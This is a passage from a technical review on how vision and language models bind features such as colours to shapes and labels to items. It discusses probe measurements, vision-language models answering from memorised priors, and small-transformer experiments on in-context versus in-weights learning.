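A June 2026 paper, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), offers a way to measure bindings that gives no credit for recognising colours and shapes. Let F be the list of colours and shapes in a picture, O the list of objects, and Z the model's vector. I(O; Z) is the number of bits that the vector reveals about the objects. The binding information is what remains after subtracting the bits it reveals about the features:

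I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

The subtraction works because the list of objects determines the list of features. For example, a picture that contains a red square must contain red.

Their main test has eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. Each picture uses six colours and six shapes, and shows 18 of the 36 objects they could form. A probe predicts whether each of the 64 objects is present.

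A probe that always answers "absent" is right about the 46 missing objects out of 64, or 71.9%. A probe that recognises every colour and shape perfectly but assumes that all 36 combinations are present is also right about 46 of the 64, namely the 18 real objects and the 28 impossible ones. Neither strategy uses any information about which colour goes with which shape, so a probe accuracy of 70% would not be evidence of binding here.

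Huang and colleagues compared several probes on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. A linear probe gives each object the score w·z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector z. A quadratic probe uses

score = zᵀWz + b,

which also multiplies these numbers together. Most of the probes read a single summary vector for the whole picture. The last one reads the vectors for all the small patches into which the model divides the picture.

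| Probe | Information about objects (of 39.9 bits) | Beyond features (of 32.9 bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary vector | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, summary vector | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Deep network, summary vector | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| Attention, all patches | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The deep network has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but detected little more binding information. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the binding information in the summary vector is quadratic, and that a linear probe can miss it. Their preferred form multiplies a reading of the colour by a reading of the shape, much as the propositional probes' binding similarity multiplies readings from two words.

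The 0.8% is probably too low. The researchers subtracted 5.4 bits of feature information, the amount a quadratic probe found, from the result of every probe on the summary vector. A linear feature probe found only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 bits from the linear result instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%, which is still far below the quadratic probe's share.

The near-perfect linear probe results on CLIP came from scenes with two objects, while these pictures have 18. Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. On another task, *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on CLIP's summary vector fell from 68.9% to 48.3% as distractors increased, but probes focused on the relevant part of the picture stayed above 99%. Crowding may not be the only obstacle,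 since *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that neither of two image encoders bound attributes reliably under a single linear readout, even with just two faces in the picture.

The studies support a narrower claim than either side of the dispute makes. For two simple objects, CLIP's vectors contain the pairing, but its matching score does not reflect it. In crowded pictures, a summary vector loses much of the pairing, although the patches can retain it. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) adds evidence that vision models use some of this patch information. A quadratic probe predicted with over 90% accuracy whether two patches belonged to the same object, and removing that signal made the models perform worse.

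### Three-legged peacocks

Image-and-text models that answer in words can usually read every image patch, not just a summary vector, but they can still answer from memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked models to count the legs of animals in 200 realistic pictures, 110 of which showed an unusual number, such as a peacock with three legs. Each question concerns one animal, so the test measures whether models answer from the picture or from memory, but not whether they can match legs to the right animal.

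Qwen3-VL 32B answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, and only 4.2% of those about altered animals. Adding 16 solved examples to the prompt, with a mix of ordinary and altered animals and a balanced set of answers, raised accuracy to 53.7%. In a harder version, a sentence before the question stated the usual number, as in "Dogs typically have 4 legs". Solved examples raised accuracy on this version from 28.9% to 51.0%.

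The improvement came from the altered animals, on which the paper reports a rise in accuracy of about 32 points. Reported accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7 points, perhaps because the examples made the usual number seem less reliable. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, because together they would produce an overall gain of only about 15 points.

Several controls suggest that the examples did more than show the range of possible answers. In a separate run, accuracy was 32.1% without examples and 54.4% with them. Accuracy was 28.4% when blank images replaced the example pictures but the answers stayed the same. Examples about animal colours raised accuracy from 32.1% to only 34.6%, while examples of counting flat shapes raised it to 43.5%.

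In another intervention, Wang and colleagues tested whether recognising the animal causes the errors. They blocked the parts of the image representation that most resembled the animal's name, such as "peacock", while the model answered. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of other parts at random lowered it to 28.2%. The model could evidently count some of the legs already, but the number stored for the animal interfered.

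The size of the correction depends on the model and the task. With 16 examples, Gemma-4 31B improved from 42.0% to 76.4% on legs, but Qwen2.5-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B gained a percentage point or less. Colours were easier. Qwen3-VL 32B named the colour of recoloured animals correctly 70.0% of the time without examples and 96.7% with them, while its accuracy on normally coloured animals fell from 91.7% to 87.9%.

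Examples helped less when the counting was hard. Gains were smaller for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. In pictures of 8 to 16 flat shapes, which have no usual number to remember, examples improved accuracy at some counts and reduced it at others, including 10 and 15. Examples seem to help a model rely on what it can already see, but not to teach it to count.

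## Training experiments in which researchers control what can be memorised

Large language models learn from text that outsiders mostly can't inspect, so researchers estimate stored associations from prompts without context or from public word counts. When researchers train a small network on data they designed, they know exactly how often each pair of items occurred together. They can make the association between two items reliable, variable or absent, save copies of the network as it learns, and measure how much its answers depend on that association.

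### Labels in the prompt or in the weights

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard design in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with each character handwritten by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a final image whose label the network had to predict.

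Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, which made up 90% of the data in most of the experiments, the final character had already appeared three times with its label. The network could also look up the label in the sequence. A second character appeared three times as well, so repeating the most frequent label was not enough. Researchers call memorising the labels "in-weights learning" and looking them up "in-context learning".

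Both strategies give the right answer on bursty training sequences, so Chan and colleagues wrote two kinds of test sequence. The first contains two characters that were absent from training, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to them. The model can learn these labels only from the prompt, and guessing between the two is right 50% of the time. The second kind keeps the training labels, but the final character doesn't appear earlier in the sequence, so the model can label it only from memory. Guessing is right about 1 time in 1,600 on these sequences.

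Several changes to the training data made the network use the prompt more:

- a larger share of bursty sequences
- more characters, from 100 up to 12,800 (including rotated and mirrored versions), so that each one occurred less often
- several possible labels per character, with one label used consistently within a sequence
- more variation between the drawings of a character.

Varying the drawings of each character favoured in-context learning, which is surprising because variation makes a character harder to recognise. The variation evidently hindered memorising a character's label more than it hindered looking the label up in the context. In-context learning appeared only when characters recurred in bursts and there were many different characters.

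In these experiments the two strategies traded off, but large language models clearly do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They set the frequency of the character at rank x to

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α.

When α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the network used only the prompt. When α = 1, the most common character appeared 100 times as often as the hundredth most common, and the network memorised the ten most common characters but could still look up the labels of new ones in the prompt. Larger values of α weakened its use of the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α near 1, but the best value for keeping both strategies may depend on how the network is trained.

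### Prompt use can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. The network's use of the prompt rose and then faded, while its reliance on memorised labels slowly grew. This happened even when every training sequence contained the answer in its context. Only a separate test could reveal the change, because the network labelled the training sequences perfectly and its training loss kept falling.

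Adding more characters slowed the decline, and setting α to 1 delayed it, but with α = 2 the network never learned to use the prompt. Deeper networks did no better. A penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the experiment ran, unless the penalty was too strong. The penalty also helped when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to attention. This result fits the standard account, in which feed-forward layers hold much of what a transformer has memorised.

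The strategy that replaces prompt use relies only partly on memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on sequences with two labelled images and a query. Suppose training always gave character X the label 24, Y the label 25 and Z the label 30. The table shows the answer each of three strategies produces when the query is X.

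| Test | Context | Look up X in the prompt | Recall the label of X | Recall it, but only if the label is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | X is 24, Y is 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | 24 | guess |
| No help from the prompt | Y is 25, Z is 30 | guess | 24 | guess |
| Right label, wrong character | Y is 24, Z is 30 | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flipped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

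The fully trained network scored 98.7% when the right label was attached to the wrong character, but barely above chance when the label was missing. It had therefore learned the hybrid strategy in the last column.

The flipped-label test swaps the labels in the prompt, as in "Paris is in Italy. Rome is in France." Early in training, the network mostly gave the label from the prompt, but by the end it always gave the memorised one. It had been able to bind labels in context and had stopped doing so, while still answering every ordinary training sequence correctly.

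The hybrid also shows how evidence from attention can mislead. During the prompt-using phase, heads in the first layer attach information about each image to the label that follows it, and heads in the second layer find the label whose attached information matches the query. Later, the first-layer heads stop doing this. The second-layer heads still copy a label from the prompt, but they now select the one that training linked to the query. A researcher who traced the answer to attention on the prompt could easily mistake this for binding, although the stored association determines which label the heads copy.

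The second layer hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put the network's final second-layer weights into earlier versions of it, those versions behaved almost exactly as before. Li, Chen and Tong had shown in a model analysed by hand that one head can serve both sources, and ordinary training produced something similar in Singh and colleagues' network.

Sharing these heads helps the network learn to use the prompt. On data with random labels, where memory was useless, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy.

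### Why the network switches

Singh and colleagues suspected that the hybrid eventually prevails because looking up the answer in the context is slightly less accurate. The query and the matching image in the context are usually different drawings, which makes them harder to match. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, prompt use persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, but in that network it hadn't completely faded by the end of training on the ordinary data either.

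A November 2026 paper gives a different explanation. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied a task with numbers instead of labels. Each prompt contains several inputs x and outputs y that follow a hidden rule β,

y = β·x + noise,

and the model has to predict the output for a new input. Training uses a fixed list of T rules. The best possible predictor for the training data simply averages the predictions of those rules, giving more weight to the ones that fit the prompt:

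prediction = Σ wₜ (βₜ·x) / Σ wₜ

wₜ = exp[−(sum of squared errors of rule t on the prompt) / 2ε²],

where ε is the size of the noise. Suppose that the training rules multiply x by 1 or by 3, and a new prompt has many precise examples of multiplying by 2.2. The memorising predictor answers about 3x, because 3 is the nearer of its stored rules. A predictor that works out the rule from the prompt answers about 2.2x. Like the hybrid strategy with labels, the memorising predictor does read the prompt, but only to choose among stored answers.

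Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the input. As the number of training samples grows, it first learns the average of the training rules, then comes close to the general solution, and finally memorises the individual rules. The general solution is approximately the memorising one without the details that identify individual rules, so on this account a model generalises because it has learned only part of the memorising solution.

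Fading also occurs in kernel regression, which has no attention heads, so competition between heads isn't necessary for it, though heads may still compete in transformers. As the theory predicted, transformers took much longer to memorise when Turnbull and Simon removed the finer statistical details of the training rules without changing the number of rules. It is less clear how the theory applies to names and countries, since there are no intermediate values between France and Laos as there are between numbers.

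### Co-occurrence at each stage of training

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested whether a network's use of context just reflects how often two words occurred together, in which case frequent pairs should benefit most. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene, and gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and the "book" in the spoken phrase "a book in it" therefore started out as different words, and the network could only learn to connect them through training.

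The test compares the probability of a spoken word after a scene that mentions the same object with its probability after a scene that mentions another one. For each of 100 nouns, the gain from context is the average of

log [P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | other scene)].

If the network gives the spoken word "book" a probability of 20% after a scene with a book and 2% after a scene with a toy, the gain is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3.

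At each saved stage of training, Wu and colleagues measured how well the number of training passages containing both versions of a word predicted the word's gain. They used R², the share of the variation in gain between words that the logarithm of this number explains. In transformers, R² rose sharply and then fell, while the gain kept growing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer kind of recurrent model, and in a transformer trained on dialogues about photographs. In LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent model, R² kept rising but the gain stayed small.

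Wu and colleagues conclude that the networks begin with co-occurrence and later rely on something richer. But R² could also fall because a network learns frequent pairs first and rarer pairs catch up. The counts would then explain less of the remaining differences, even if every link came from co-occurrence. A stronger test would measure the gain for words whose two versions never occurred together in training.

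The paper relates its results to binding, but the gain mostly measures stored associations between scene tokens and spoken ones. Nothing in the prompt links the scene token for "book" to the spoken one, so the scene must be activating an association the network has already stored. The test sentences, such as "I love this", also don't require the network to work out who has which object. A scene in which the child holds a book and the mother holds a box, followed by a question about the child, would test whether it can.

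The researchers also found the attention heads that carry information from the scene to the prediction. Late in training, switching off these heads, about seven on average, raised the surprisal of the correct word (the negative logarithm of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads left it nearly unchanged at 4.76. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized image-and-text model, they saw many heads with a similar attention pattern but did not systematically test whether the model depends on them.

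### Pictures and positional shortcuts

Training data can also affect how a network binds when memorised associations don't help. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task, in which the pairs are random. The task lists coloured shapes, gives each shape an item, and then asks which item goes with a colour. If the circle is red and has item 5, the answer for red is item 5.

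A 12-layer transformer trained on text with up to eight shapes solved this task perfectly, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists. The researchers then trained it on pictures of the shapes and returned it to text. It scored 69.5% on the longer lists, although it had never seen more than eight shapes at once.

To see what had changed, the researchers used the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which swaps activations so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. The text-only network matched positions. If red was in the third pair, for example, it selected the item whose shape was also in the third pair. After training on pictures, the network attached the colour to the shape and matched by content. Position doesn't help with pictures, because a red circle can appear anywhere in them.

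The change of mechanism appeared across the training runs and with three image encoders, so it is well supported. How much the pictures contributed to the higher accuracy is less certain. Pictures give a network many more tokens to read, so Buzeta and colleagues also trained a text-only version with 100 meaningless tokens between pairs. It scored 57.5%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. The remaining difference of 12 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. Training on pictures first and then adding the meaningless tokens gave a clearer advantage, with a score of 83.6%.

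The researchers also gave the picture-trained network an extra task, naming the shape that had a given colour or the colour of a given shape. They introduced this task in text before the pictures and continued it with the pictures. This practice could itself encourage a network to attach colours to shapes. Giving the text-only network the same practice would separate this effect from that of the pictures.

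In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to find the value of a variable by following a chain of up to four assignments, with irrelevant assignments mixed in. The network first guessed numbers at random, then used a shortcut, favouring assignments near the start of the program. It eventually learned to follow the chain with only more training on the same kind of text, without pictures.

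Large models show a weaker version of the contrast Buzeta and colleagues found. They compared three generations of Qwen models with their versions trained on images. The table gives the strength of matching by content divided by the strength of matching by position, measured with the same kind of swap.

| Generation | Text model | Image-and-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
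| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

All the ratios are above 1, so even the text models relied more on content than on position. The small text-only network, by contrast, used position almost exclusively. The image versions retrieved facts from long texts more accurately, with Qwen3-VL-8B scoring 76.0% and Qwen3-8B 62.6% on one task. But the extra training of the released image models may also have differed in other ways.

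Blocking every attention path to trace the full mechanism in Qwen would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained probes to predict an object's colour from the model's activations at the word for its shape. The probes were more accurate in the image versions. This is consistent with matching by content, but it doesn't show that the models use the colour information to answer.

### Training conditions for binding

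*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, November 2026) is the most direct study of how binding develops. Their networks read sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words and new pairs each time.

To test for binding tags, Li and Webb estimated each tag by averaging activations, as Feng and Steinhardt did. They then swapped one entity's tag for the other's at the final word, which names the entity being asked about. If the network uses such tags, it should now give the other entity's attribute. They call the share of prompts in which this happens the flip rate. They computed the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the estimated tags couldn't work by carrying the identity of particular words.

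The flip rate was 100% with a large vocabulary and no restrictions on how words were used, but 23% with only five words. Five words allow at most 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 800 different prompts, so a network could memorise the answer to each instead of learning a general method.

The other manipulation restricted each word to one role in training, either entity or attribute. When the researchers reversed those roles in the test, the flip rate fell to 44%. This result calls for caution because the manipulation didn't give the network a stored answer that could compete with the prompt. Knowing that "tall" is an attribute doesn't reveal whether Alice or Bob is tall. The reversed test is also unusually hard, roughly like being told that Tall is Alice. Names and countries keep their roles in ordinary text, yet Feng and Steinhardt could exchange tags in LLaMA almost perfectly.

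A related task shows more clearly that a network can be accurate while relying on a shortcut. The network saw an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a new sequence in the same way. When any of 100 words could appear as A or B, exchanging the activations for the two patterns changed 98% of answers. When each word could appear only as A or only as B, the exchange changed almost no answers, although the network still completed ordinary test sequences almost perfectly. It had learned which words were A and which were B, so it failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

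When the vocabulary was small, networks first solved this task using word statistics and switched to a general mechanism only much later. The order was reversed for the handwritten characters, where the general strategy came first and then faded. One likely reason is that memorised character labels were always right, whereas the pattern task always required some information from the prompt. More training therefore doesn't in general favour either the prompt or the weights as the source of the answer.

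Li and Webb also found a flip rate of 100% in a network with no attention, and concluded that varied data matters more than architecture. But in Chan and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks never scored above chance on the test of prompt use, even with data on which transformers succeeded. An important difference between the tasks is that Li and Webb's network received the whole sequence at once, with each entity and attribute in a fixed place, while a recurrent network has to retain earlier items as it processes the sequence. The fixed layout also makes it hard to distinguish the tag for the first pair from a record of its position.

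### From small networks to large models

In these experiments, a memorised association is usually either fully reliable or useless. Associations in ordinary text fall in between, since a CEO is often but not always male and a capital rarely changes. Chan and colleagues' varied labels come closest to this. Combining them with the flipped-label test would show how reliable a stored association has to be before a network stops following the prompt. Researchers could then compare that threshold with how large models behave on facts and stereotypes of known frequency.

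Large models haven't generally lost the ability to use their prompts. The commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed nearly every false sentence, even though they had far more training than any of these small networks. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language might delay fading. Companies also train their models to follow instructions, which directly rewards use of the prompt.

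Prompt use might still fade during training for particular kinds of prompt. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled the choice between using the prompt and using the weights as a gate, and derived conditions under which prompt use emerges and later disappears. They then produced similar in-context and in-weights behaviour in a full large language model by giving it extra training on selected prompts. Such training can evidently push a large model towards either source, but this doesn't establish that the model's original training follows the same course.

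Even when a large model uses the prompt, its skill depends on what it saw in training. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that Pythia and Llama models did worse on an in-context task as the tokens in it became rarer. In Llama models, performance dropped sharply at the point in the vocabulary where 28,000 rare, non-English tokens begin. A network that had learned a completely general lookup procedure would handle rare and common tokens equally well. Comparisons between familiar and made-up names in large models therefore need to allow for the possibility that a model does worse with a made-up name because it can't process the tokens as well, and not because it has no stored fact to use.
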